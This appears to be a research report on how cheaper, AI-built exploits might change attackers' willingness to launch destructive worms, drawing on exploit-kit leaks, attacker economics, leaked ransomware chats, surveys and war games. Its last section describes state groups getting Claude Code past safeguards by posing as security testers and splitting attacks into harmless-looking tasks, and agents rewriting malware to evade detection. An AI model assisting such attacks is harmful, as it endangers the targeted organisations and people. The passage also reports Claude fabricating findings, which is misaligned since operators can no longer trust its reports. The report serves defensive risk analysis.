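Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 exploits through three successive users. The group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) does the same for a second kit, which Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) describes as probably government-designed. The dates below are when researchers first saw each user, who may have had the kit earlier.

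| Kit | First seen | User | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | February 2025 | Customer of a surveillance company | Highly targeted operations |
| Coruna | July 2025 | Suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| Coruna | December 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Theft of cryptocurrency through fake finance and gambling sites |
| DarkSword | November 2025 | Unidentified group | Spying on Saudi users through a site that imitated Snapchat |
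| DarkSword | November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | Spying on users in Turkey |
| DarkSword | December 2025 | The same suspected Russian group | Data theft from visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| DarkSword | January 2026 | Another PARS Defense customer | Spying on users in Malaysia |
| DarkSword, leaked version | March 2026 | TA446, a group linked to the Russian state | Emails that led iPhone users to the exploits |

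The iPhone hacking tool Coruna passed from a surveillance customer to ordinary criminals in about ten months. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not know how it changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The surveillance customer and a suspected Russian group that also used it had both chosen their targets carefully. The criminals attacked any vulnerable iPhone that opened their web pages, regardless of location, and installed software that searched for bank details and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

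Some users were less skilled than the kits' developers. The Chinese group once put a test version of Coruna online by mistake, which revealed the kit's name and the internal names of its exploits. The group that attacked Saudi users deployed versions of DarkSword that failed to match the exploit to the phone's software. Both groups still carried out attacks, so a finished tool seems to let people run operations they could not have built themselves.

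DarkSword is the closer parallel to the NSA leak, because a version of it became public. Google described the kit on 18 March 2026, and within a week somebody had posted a newer version on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Jungco, 2026, *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*). Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) write in *Three lessons from DarkSword* that full source code for such a tool almost never gets beyond states and spyware vendors. A researcher at the security company Lookout told The Hacker News (2026) that even unskilled attackers could use the leaked version. iVerify estimated that about 270 million devices were vulnerable (Hackread, *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*).

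An early adopter was again a state-linked group, TA446, which was using the leaked kit before the end of March. Dataconomy quotes Proofpoint as saying it had never seen the group go after Apple devices before. TA446 was already willing to spy on people, and the leak led it to pursue a new kind of target. Proofpoint blocked every message sent to its own customers, but the attempts show the group's willingness just as much as if they had succeeded.

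There is less evidence that DarkSword reached criminals. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that both kits reached organised criminal groups and others who previously lacked the money or skill for such exploits. But it gives no example for DarkSword, and Google describes the users it saw before the leak as surveillance vendors and suspected state groups. The suspected Russian group's version collected cryptocurrency wallet data, but also messages, location history and health records, so the group was not obviously trying to steal money.

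States may sometimes appear to be the quickest to use a leak only because security companies have followed groups like TA446 for years and recognise their methods. A newcomer who used the leaked kit on a few dozen phones might escape notice or be recorded as another unidentified attacker. Large destructive worms are much harder to overlook, so the absence of a hobbyist worm in 2017 is better evidence that hobbyists did not use leaked tools than the absence of a known hobbyist among DarkSword's users.

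### How patches affect the comparison with AI

Patches already existed in all three cases that involved exploits. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the leak. Most of Coruna's flaws were years old, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, and the kit did not work on current iPhones. Apple had fixed all of DarkSword's flaws before the kit became public. If an attacker used AI to find a new flaw, there might be no patch, so the attacker would not have to act before targets installed one. Defenders would also have no published leak to warn them. These cases may therefore understate how many willing people would manage to attack.

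For states, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Halstead and Righetti point out that a state loses little by using a leaked exploit in a worm, because the exploit will soon be useless anyway, whereas the state could save a secret exploit for espionage. They think Russia could probably have made an elite exploit itself in 2017, while North Korea probably could not. Russia's use of the NSA tools is therefore weak evidence that it would use a secret exploit the same way.

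There are also very few cases. Only the NSA leak released exploits suited to a data-damaging worm, and two such worms are known to have followed, WannaCry and NotPetya. If WannaCry escaped by accident, NotPetya is the only one that somebody clearly chose to launch.

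## Why capable states and criminals often hold back

Past attacks seldom show why capable actors hold back from releasing destructive worms, so researchers also have to reason about what each type of attacker stands to gain or lose.

### Criminals who want money

A single release of a worm can hit far more victims than a criminal gang could break into one at a time. Halstead and Righetti weigh this against the attention a worm attracts. Damage in many countries brings diplomatic pressure, which raises the risk of prosecution. The worm may also infect the country that shelters the gang, giving that country's government a reason to stop tolerating the gang. A ransomware gang also has to negotiate with its victims, which takes more work when it hits many small ones than when it picks a few rich ones.

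A gang can lose state protection even without releasing a worm. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it made arrests over the DarkSide group's attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, after the attack caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. The arrests came in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia has had much less reason to cooperate with the United States since then, so gangs in Russia may now worry less about attacking foreign victims. They still have reason to avoid Russian victims, which is consistent with some of the registry worms exempting Russian-language computers.

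### Why most possible attacks never happen

Criminals also ignore a great many attacks that would work. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, start from the puzzle that most internet users neglect most security advice, yet by the estimates they cite fewer than 5% have an account hijacked in a year. Their explanation is that an attacker who goes after a whole population needs to make a profit on the population, and a few easy victims are not enough. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit is:

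U = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here N is the number of users attacked, p is the chance that a user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. The attack loses money if too few people fall for it, if the typical victim has little worth taking, or if banks catch most of the fraud. Attackers may also pass up a profitable attack if another one pays better.

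Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker's expected gain is one ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

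A worm avoids part of this problem, because infecting a million machines takes little more effort than infecting a thousand. But the attacker still has to turn the machines into money, and *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that this is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money out of reach, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Criminals could sell infected machines located in developed countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

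At those prices, the 230,000 machines that WannaCry infected would have sold for $41,000 at most. Ransom payments brought in more, but still only about a dollar per machine. Herley's prices are old, and WannaCry's broken payment system must have reduced its income. Even so, a worm could earn a hundred times as much per machine and still make less than a single large bank robbery.

These arguments apply only to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and well-resourced groups that pursue particular targets. They also exclude vandalism, where the victim loses far more than the attacker gains, as is often the case with worms that damage data.

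### Attackers who avoid work

Another model, from *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), explains why criminals make so little use of new exploits. It assumes that attackers put off the work of a new exploit for as long as the old one is profitable, whereas security advice often assumes that they will eventually exploit any flaw they can.

In their model, a mass attacker pays a large cost up front to develop an exploit and very little to keep it running. Income then declines as users install patches. The attacker chooses when to add a new exploit, and the best time, T*, is:

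T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, and N is the number of target machines. Δθ is the extra share of machines the new exploit would make reachable, λ is the rate at which users patch, and δ measures how heavily the attacker discounts future income. A costly exploit makes the attacker wait longer, while higher revenue or more newly reachable machines shorten the wait. If the new flaw is in the same version of a program that the attacker can already exploit, Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to exploit it.

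Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on data from the security company Symantec, which covered up to three years of attacks on each of more than a million computers. They paired successive attacks on similar machines, for 2.3 million observations, and checked whether both attacks used the same flaw. Repeated use of one flaw was the most common pattern for every type of software. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that attackers replace an exploit after two years.

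One exception to the model is directly relevant to AI. The model predicts that attackers will rarely use two flaws in the same version of a program, but they did so with Internet Explorer 7. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws whose exploit code was almost identical. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, which removed attackers' reluctance to use it.

The data are good evidence that mass attackers used to be slow to adopt new exploits, but weaker evidence that they were choosing to avoid work. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, in which case the delays would reflect a lack of capability. They doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their model also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hits, and the data date from 2013 or earlier.

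### What a state would lose

When a state considers putting an exploit into a worm, the exploit's other uses matter more than its development cost. An exploit kept secret can give the state access to its rivals' systems for years, but a worm would reveal the flaw to everyone. Halstead and Righetti add that states in practice tolerate espionage by other states but not destructive attacks. A state that puts an elite exploit into a worm therefore gives up valuable espionage, which carries little diplomatic risk, for an attack that carries a lot.

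Attackers also risk blowback, meaning damage to their own country or its allies, as when NotPetya damaged Russian companies. North Korea has few systems connected to the internet, so it faces less direct risk, but a worm could hit China, which gives it aid and accounts for most of its trade.

Few states want to cause indiscriminate damage outside a war, and during one they may have better ways to cause it. Halstead and Righetti cite military analysts who think cyberattacks are often less effective than physical ones. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), a modelling study funded by the US Navy, offers some indirect support. It found that when two sides are equally skilled, offensive cyber teams help most by supporting objectives outside cyberspace, and less by trying to wear down the enemy's cyber forces. These results come from early runs of an abstract model, which compares different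 uses of cyber teams rather than cyberattacks with physical attacks.

War and sanctions weaken several of these restraints. A government that already faces heavy sanctions has less trade and goodwill to lose, and one that is short of money may turn to crime. A country at war may want the chaos that a worm causes and may accept damage elsewhere. If incentives explain restraint, it should be weakest in North Korea and Russia, so those two countries are useful tests of that explanation.

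### North Korea and Russia since 2017

North Korea has raised billions of dollars through cybercrime, very little of it from the WannaCry worm. Its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, over 300 times what WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received. In 2025 they stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, about 6,000 times the WannaCry amount, though it is unclear how much they will keep. Halstead and Righetti think this success may make North Korea less likely to try another worm.

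The order of events weakens that argument. The Bangladesh theft took place in February 2016, 15 months before WannaCry, so North Korea already knew how much a targeted theft could earn when it built the worm. Profitable targeted theft gives it less need for a worm, but evidently did not rule one out. North Korea may also have lacked another suitable exploit.

Russia's case is harder to judge. Halstead and Righetti say that Russia has released no worm since NotPetya, but the source they cite dates from 2022, so it cannot support the claim for later years. The claim seems too broad even for 2022. Hours before the invasion of Ukraine that February, attackers presumably working for Russia wiped computers in Ukraine with malware that included a component for spreading within a victim's local network. The security company ESET, which analysed the malware, called that component a worm.

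It did not spread around the world as NotPetya had, and that difference may matter most. Russia seems quite willing to destroy data. In December 2025, attackers tried to wipe computers in Poland's energy sector, and ESET attributed the attempt with medium confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group behind NotPetya. If ESET is right, the risk of a diplomatic crisis with a NATO country did not deter Russia from attempting a destructive attack. The attackers still picked their targets, which suggests Russia is more reluctant to lose control of an attack than to cause damage.

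The absence of a second NotPetya may have less reassuring explanations than fear of blowback. Russia may have had no exploit it was willing to give up, or may have found missiles more useful once the invasion began. A state can also wipe many computers without an elite exploit or a worm, so counting only worms understates its willingness to destroy data.

### Lone attackers and terrorist groups

A hobbyist has no trade, allies or espionage programme to protect. Halstead and Righetti think that for some hobbyists, political beliefs, the wish to show off or a desire to cause damage can outweigh the fear of prosecution. That fear has some basis, because authorities have often caught the people behind worms. But it deters only attackers who expect to be caught and have thought about how far their worm might spread, and several early worm writers apparently had not.

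The desire for status can also limit destruction, because someone who wants to impress other hackers needs a worm that works and gets noticed, but doesn't need it to wipe anything. Sasser spread without damaging files, whereas ILOVEYOU corrupted them. Wanting status makes people willing to release worms, but we can't infer much from that desire about what the worms will do.

Terrorist groups, by contrast, may want widespread harm, and prosecution may hardly deter them. Yet no known terrorist group has launched a major data-damaging worm. Halstead and Righetti add that if a terrorist group had been behind one of the unattributed worms, it would plausibly have claimed credit. However, they are unsure whether any such group had the skill to make a worm in the years when worms were common, so the lack of attacks may be only weak evidence that they were unwilling. Terrorists may also see little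 reason to switch from violence, which frightens people more than a broken computer does, though this too is a guess about their motives.

### If AI made exploits cheap

Cheaper exploits would most clearly reduce the opportunity cost of using one. Buyers' advertised prices give a rough idea of its current size. The buyer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete set of iPhone exploits, according to *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post by lucavauda. A state has to want the result badly to use up something worth millions. If it could replace the exploit in a week for a few thousand dollars, it would have little reason to save it for spying.

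The work-averse attacker would change too. Allodi and colleagues point out that as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, their model becomes the older one, in which an attacker may use any flaw at any time. But the exploit is only part of the cost of an attack. Herley, who calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", also counts the cost of finding suitable victims and getting money out of them. AI might well reduce those costs too, for instance by handling ransom negotiations, but an AI model that only wrote exploits would not.

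Competition would also limit profits. If a cheap exploit is available to everyone, many gangs will reach the same machines and, by Florêncio and Herley's reasoning, have to share the proceeds. Defenders may also react faster. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that when flaws were disclosed immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more systems, but their total volume fell slightly. They attribute the fall to security companies hurrying to produce countermeasures. That effect would be weaker for an undisclosed flaw found by AI.

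The risks of blowback and punishment do not depend on the price of the exploit. A worm built on a cheap exploit would spread just as unpredictably, anger the same governments and expose the attackers to the same risk of arrest. AI might strengthen blowback as a deterrent if attackers skipped the careful testing that an expensive exploit encourages and their worms became harder to control. AI could also weaken that deterrent by helping skilled attackers confine a worm to one country. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

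For criminals, there is a serious argument that cheap exploits would not lead to more worms, because they would make targeted attacks cheaper too. But a targeted attacker has to find the few victims worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that targeting works only when wealth is both visible and concentrated in a few targets. In an example from his 2016 paper, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones.

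Now suppose AI makes each attempt 50 times cheaper, so one success in 1,000 is enough. By the same formula, the sign needs to be only ten times more common among good targets. A larger number of crude ways to choose victims would then be profitable, and a gang could attack companies that are not worth its time today.

The blogger lucavauda argues instead that once an attempt costs almost nothing, attackers no longer need to select targets and can just make more attempts. He may be right, but the extra attempts need not involve worms. A gang could use AI to run thousands of separate break-ins, stop whenever it liked, avoid Russian victims and demand a ransom only from those able to pay. That would give it much of a worm's reach with less publicity. If so, cheap exploits would lead criminals to attempt theft and extortion more often without making them much more willing to release a worm that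 damages data.

The argument applies only to attackers who want money. A state at war may want to cause disruption even if it makes no money from it, and a hobbyist looking for recognition gains nothing from a better way to rob companies.

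## What attackers, survey respondents and war-game players say they would do

Arguments from incentives depend on guesses about what attackers want. Some attackers have said what they want, in interviews or in private messages that later leaked. Researchers have also asked students whether they would attack critical infrastructure (services a country depends on, such as power and water), and have watched officials and military officers decide in war games whether to use a cyber weapon. Unlike a list of past incidents, this evidence can cover attacks that nobody has ever made. But people lie, boast and misjudge themselves, so it matters who they were talking to and how an honest answer could have hurt them.

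### What gangs promise in public

Many ransomware gangs lease their software to affiliates, who break into victims' systems and share the ransom with the gang. Several gangs have announced which targets their affiliates must not attack. DarkSide's rules barred attacks on hospitals, hospices, schools, universities, non-profits and government agencies, according to Threatpost. The list did not include pipelines, and in May 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried roughly 45% of the US East Coast's liquid fuel.

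DarkSide responded to the outcry with a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site. It said the gang's goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check every company its affiliates wanted to encrypt. Fortune's *Colonial Pipeline hackers dark web site no longer accessible* (2021) reported that DarkSide still posted what appeared to be three new victims on 12 May. Affiliates may have broken into those companies before the promise, so the listings don't prove it was insincere. DarkSide's site went offline too soon afterwards for anyone to see whether the gang would keep its promise.

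A gang called BlackMatter, which appeared that July, published a longer list of organisations it said it would not extort: health care, critical infrastructure, oil and gas, defence, non-profit and government. In *An interview with BlackMatter* (Smilyanets, 2021), one of its representatives gave openly self-interested reasons. The representative said that encrypting critical infrastructure would "attract unwanted attention", and that the gang checked each target for "potential negative consequences for us". The representative thought the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the meat company JBS were a key reason why DarkSide and another gang, REvil, had closed.

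The Record's *White House sees 'sign' in new ransomware group's pledge* reported that a senior White House official took the pledge as a sign that American pressure on Russia was working. In September 2021 BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, an Iowa farm services company, and demanded $5.9 million. The security company Huntress says the attack threatened to disrupt the US food supply. Tom's Hardware's *FBI, NSA Warn Cybersecurity Experts of Impending BlackMatter Ransomware Attacks* reports that an official warning then put the gang's demands at between $80,000 and $15 million.

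BlackMatter could claim that it had kept its promise because its website listed only nuclear plants, other power plants and water treatment facilities as examples of critical infrastructure, according to the security company Rapid7 (2021). American officials also include food and agriculture. The US health department (HHS) was more cautious than the White House official. Its *Demystifying BlackMatter* notes the gang's promise to spare hospitals but still rates the threat to health care as elevated.

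These lists are partly advertising. When Smilyanets pointed out that BlackMatter's website and its forum posts named different sectors, the representative said the difference was "related to marketing". A gang can easily publish a list of forbidden targets to show potential affiliates that it is careful and may not attract the police. The lists are therefore better evidence of what gangs fear than of what they will do. They are fairly convincing evidence of fear, because the restrictions tightened just after the Colonial Pipeline attack brought a strong American reaction. REvil also announced new limits then, including a rule that affiliates needed approval for every target.

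Public statements can also exaggerate how willing a gang is to attack. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Conti gang announced its "full support" and threatened to strike the critical infrastructure of anyone who attacked Russia. Threats are as easy to make as promises, and Conti had an obvious reason to please the Russian government.

### What gangs write to each other

Conti's announcement led a Ukrainian researcher to leak the gang's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses 168,624 messages that 463 users sent through one of the gang's servers between June 2020 and February 2022. The leak is probably genuine, because gaps in the logs match periods when law enforcement disrupted the gang, and the bitcoin addresses fit those already known.

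The messages show that Conti had a rule against attacking health care, and that members argued about what it meant. Someone called pin, possibly an affiliate, defended an attack on a sports treatment centre by saying it had no resuscitation unit. One of Conti's main developers replied that the gang did not allow ransoming health care.

Yet the leak also contains a proposal to attack hundreds of hospitals at once. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that by late October 2020 Conti's network of infected computers included machines at 428 American medical facilities. A manager called Target told colleagues to attack US clinics that week and added, "There will be panic." Target seems to have regarded the publicity as an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that criminals avoid attention.

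Counting Target's message as 428 intended attacks would greatly overestimate what followed. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned health-care executives two days later, and Krebs on Security found that at least a dozen health-care organisations (about 3% of 428) suffered ransomware attacks that week, which was not much worse than usual. The Record's *Inside Conti leaks* (2022) instead describes a wave of attacks against some 400 hospitals in the United States and Britain, but that figure looks more like Target's goal than a count of victims. The warning may have prevented the other attacks, or Conti may have lacked the means or changed its mind.

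On 14 May 2021 Conti attacked Ireland's national health service. The service needed until 21 September to restore all its systems, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million, according to a second Krebs on Security article (2022). Conti gave the Irish the decryption tool for free, which doesn't quite fit Gray and colleagues' presumption that it chose money over morals. Still, the rule against attacking hospitals seems to have had little effect until the damage was public.

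Former Conti members went on to form Black Basta, whose messages were also leaked. A person using the name ExploitWhispers released just under 200,000 of them in February 2025, according to The Record. *BlackBasta Leaks* (BushidoToken, 2025) follows the gang's discussion of its May 2024 attack on Ascension, one of the largest American hospital chains. The attack forced Ascension to divert ambulances and exposed the personal data of up to 5.6 million patients. Ascension took about six weeks to restore its electronic medical records.

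The gang's negotiator, tinker, worried that a patient would die and that the authorities would call the attack terrorism. He expected the FBI to get involved and feared that sanctions against Conti would stop Ascension from paying. Another member, nn, proposed giving Ascension the decryption tool for free as soon as he learned that the victim was a group of hospitals. Tinker agreed, but wanted to demand tens of millions of dollars, or more than $100 million, for the stolen data. In the end the gang gave Ascension the tool and claimed to have deleted the data, apparently without getting a ransom. The operator gg wrote that they were "pentesters" (people who test a company's security by breaking in), not "killers", and told the others to stop attacking hospitals.

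BushidoToken concludes that Western pressure is changing which targets these gangs choose. The messages are good evidence that the gang was afraid, but the fear came too late to protect Ascension. Members had collected Ascension employees' email addresses six months before the attack, so the gang had plenty of time to find out what the company did. Fear and perhaps guilt changed how the gang treated Ascension, but risk modelers need to know whether they would have prevented the attack.

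Other gangs have not adopted the rule or do not follow it. Health-ISAC's *Threat Actor Profile Interlock Ransomware* (2026) lists health first among the sectors that Interlock, a gang active this year, has notably hit. The ban on Russian targets seems stronger but also has exceptions. In Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*, an analyst at the security company Intel 471 says that Black Basta went ahead with an attack on a South Korean car-parts company even though many of the infected computers allegedly belonged to the company's Russian office.

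Private messages are more trustworthy than interviews because the writers did not expect outsiders to read them, but they were still writing for colleagues and bosses. BushidoToken can't tell whether gg was serious or sarcastic when he first expressed concern about cancer patients. In the same leak, gg said the gang had taken about 1.4 terabytes of data and suggested telling the victim it had taken 3. This is a reason to distrust gangs' messages to their victims, another large body of leaked text. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses 208 of the LockBit gang's negotiation chats to find recurring tactics. Such chats can show how a gang bargains, but a negotiator will claim to be as ruthless or as reasonable as suits the negotiation.

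Leakers have motives as well. ExploitWhispers claimed to be punishing Black Basta for attacking Russian banks, but Intel 471 could not confirm that any such attacks had happened.

All these rules depend on somebody approving each victim before the attack. The maker of a worm gives up that control, so a gang that took its list seriously would have another reason to avoid worms. That reason is probably weak, since gangs often attacked hospitals they could have identified in advance.

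### What students say they would do

Leaks show only what existing gang members think, so researchers have mostly surveyed students to learn about everyone else. In 2012 the criminologist Thomas Holt and his colleague Max Kilger published a survey of 357 students at an American university, 11% of them from abroad. They asked about online and offline protests, and about physical and electronic attacks on critical infrastructure. The answers can be used to check whether the same factors predict willingness to attack physically and electronically.

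Later surveys asked about particular kinds of cyberattack and looked for what predicts willingness to commit them. Holt, Kilger and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Correlates of Individual Willingness to Engage in Ideologically Motivated Cyberattacks*, compared how willing students in Taiwan and the United States were to deface websites, which means replacing a site's content with a political message. *Examining the Impact of Deterrence on the Willingness to Commit Politically Motivated* attacks, a survey of 775 American students, covered defacement and attacks on critical infrastructure. Students who expected legal punishment were no less willing to make either kind of attack, but informal deterrence, such as the disapproval of friends and family, did matter.

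*Perceived formal and informal sanctions on the willingness to commit cyber attacks* found the same result for defacing websites, breaking into bank servers and searching government servers. *Neutralizing Cyber Attacks* tested a different predictor, the excuses people use to make wrongdoing feel acceptable, such as the belief that nobody really gets hurt. Students who accepted more of these excuses were more willing to commit every attack in the study, even after accounting for computer skills, time spent online, friends' behaviour and being male.

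The result about punishment deserves the most caution. Students answering a survey face no risk of arrest, so the threat of prison is unlikely to affect their answers much. They also may never have thought about how police trace an attack. Holt and colleagues have since studied real ideological cyberattacks, including defacements, data breaches and attacks that knock websites offline. In MSUToday's *Putting understudied terrorists under a microscope* (2019), the researchers suggest that such attacks have increased partly because they may be less likely to lead to arrest. If so, legal punishment matters more to real attackers than the surveys imply.

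Surveys of this size also cannot measure rare willingness, which matters most when the class of attackers is large. Even if none of 357 students said they would launch a destructive attack, the true share could be as high as 0.8%, by the usual 95% standard. Among a million hobbyist hackers, that would be about 8,000 people. A researcher would need to survey about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding even one willing person if only one in 100,000 were willing.

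The surveys could also overstate willingness, which would be just as serious an error. If 1% of the students chose the most violent answer as a joke, a naive calculation would count 10,000 hobbyists as willing on the basis of those three or four answers. The students also aren't hobbyist hackers. People who spend years learning to break into computers may be more willing to attack than the average student, or may understand the consequences better. The surveys help identify what makes a person more or less willing, but they can't establish the probability for TA1 or TA2.

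### A cyber weapon in a war game

War games let researchers study people closer to the real decision-makers. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and other places in several countries. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71% were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

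Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Playing both took about three hours.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams received an exploit that would probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had the same kind of exploit against them, a situation the researchers call a vulnerability. The rest had both or neither. The table shows how often teams used the exploit, put their nuclear forces on alert or used nuclear weapons.

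| Condition | Used exploit, first scenario | Used exploit, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half that share | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | Had no exploit | Had no exploit | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | Had no exploit | Had no exploit | 28% | 0% |

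In the milder crisis, teams that were themselves vulnerable used the exploit about half as often, which suggests that fear of retaliation restrained them. That restraint disappeared once the enemy invaded. The difference between 82% and 92% is too small to mean much with only about 29 teams in each condition, assuming an even split. Slightly more than 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

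Players most often said they used the exploit to limit the enemy's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than other options, or thought the enemy might not find out who was responsible. Those who held back worried about nuclear retaliation or wanted to save the exploit for later. Schneider and colleagues think the players were overconfident. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost identical words, including for the uncertainties, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

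These percentages apply only once a crisis has begun, so they don't measure a state's yearly willingness to use a cyber weapon. Suppose a state faces a crisis as grave as the second scenario once every 50 years on average and uses its exploit in 90% of such crises. Its yearly willingness, before anyone knows whether a crisis will come, is about 1.8%.

The design also made the exploit unusually attractive. Schneider and colleagues made it much more effective than a real one was likely to be, so that the result would be convincing if teams ignored it. A real exploit would probably work this well only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. The later paper *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that such centralisation can itself create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The exploit also hit a single military target, with no risk of spreading to allies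 or the players' own country, so a team willing to use it might well refuse to release a worm that damages data.

Players made one move in each scenario, and no opponent struck back. They knew that nobody would die and that no voters would blame them. These conditions probably made them bolder. But only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so they did not treat the game as a chance to try everything.

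War-game players may still give more considered answers than survey respondents. In one comparison, 97.5% of players in an online session correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of survey respondents given the same material. The format can also change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both methods to study whether more specialised nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. The survey results suggested that they do, but the effect was weaker in the war game.

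No published game appears to have given players cyber weapons built with AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental games, but the recent exercise it cites is about AI inside nuclear command systems. A game about AI-built exploits would need to change how easily a team could replace one. Players in the 2023 game had a reason to use their exploit quickly because they did not know how long it would last, but some saved it because they had only one. A steady supply would weaken both reasons, and it isn't clear whether teams would then attack more or less.

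### Where the answers agree and conflict

Gang members, students and war-game players all seem more willing to attack when they can think of the attack as mild. BlackMatter's representative said that its business "does not harm individuals", and gg described his gang as pentesters. The students who accepted such excuses were the most willing to attack. Many war-game players chose the cyber exploit because it seemed less provocative than an air strike. If this pattern holds for worms, people who expect to cause only a nuisance will be the most willing to release one.

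The answers conflict on how much the threat of punishment matters. Black Basta's members discussed the FBI and sanctions at length, whereas students' expectations of legal punishment made no difference to what they said they would do. In the war game, the threat of retaliation mattered in the mild crisis but not in the severe one. The gang's messages deserve more weight than the students' answers on this question because its members had committed real crimes and could go to prison for them. But they were deciding what to do after an attack. A lone hobbyist who has never dealt with the police and is deciding whether to release a first worm may be more like the students.

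## What attackers have done with AI since 2025

Anyone who uses a commercial AI model to plan a break-in leaves a record with the company that runs the model. These records can show what attackers want before they attack. Attackers also posture less in them than in interviews or public promises because they are trying to get work done, although many lie to the model about who they are. Anthropic and Google have published many cases since 2025, and academics have studied how members of criminal forums use and discuss AI.

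The cases leave little doubt that attackers of every kind will use AI. It is less clear whether AI has led anyone to attempt an attack they would not otherwise have wanted to make.

### Espionage by states

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, says only that the group was likely linked to China.

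The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the victim's network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also made things up, reporting stolen passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

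People still chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take, and these are the decisions that reveal willingness. The campaign suggests that AI lets a few operators attack many targets at once, which would raise the attempt rate. The campaign provides little evidence about willingness, because states were spying on targets like these long before they had AI.

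Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a similar case. It involved a group, GTG-20006, whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Its AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) tested its malware against security products and kept rewriting it until it went undetected. The group's tools included DarkSword, the iPhone kit that leaked in March 2026.

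GTG-20006 also took over the central account server of a North African government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. It could presumably have done serious damage, but Anthropic describes only theft. This is some evidence that a unit whose job is spying keeps spying when it gets better tools, but only weak evidence of Russian restraint, since other Russian hackers do destroy data.

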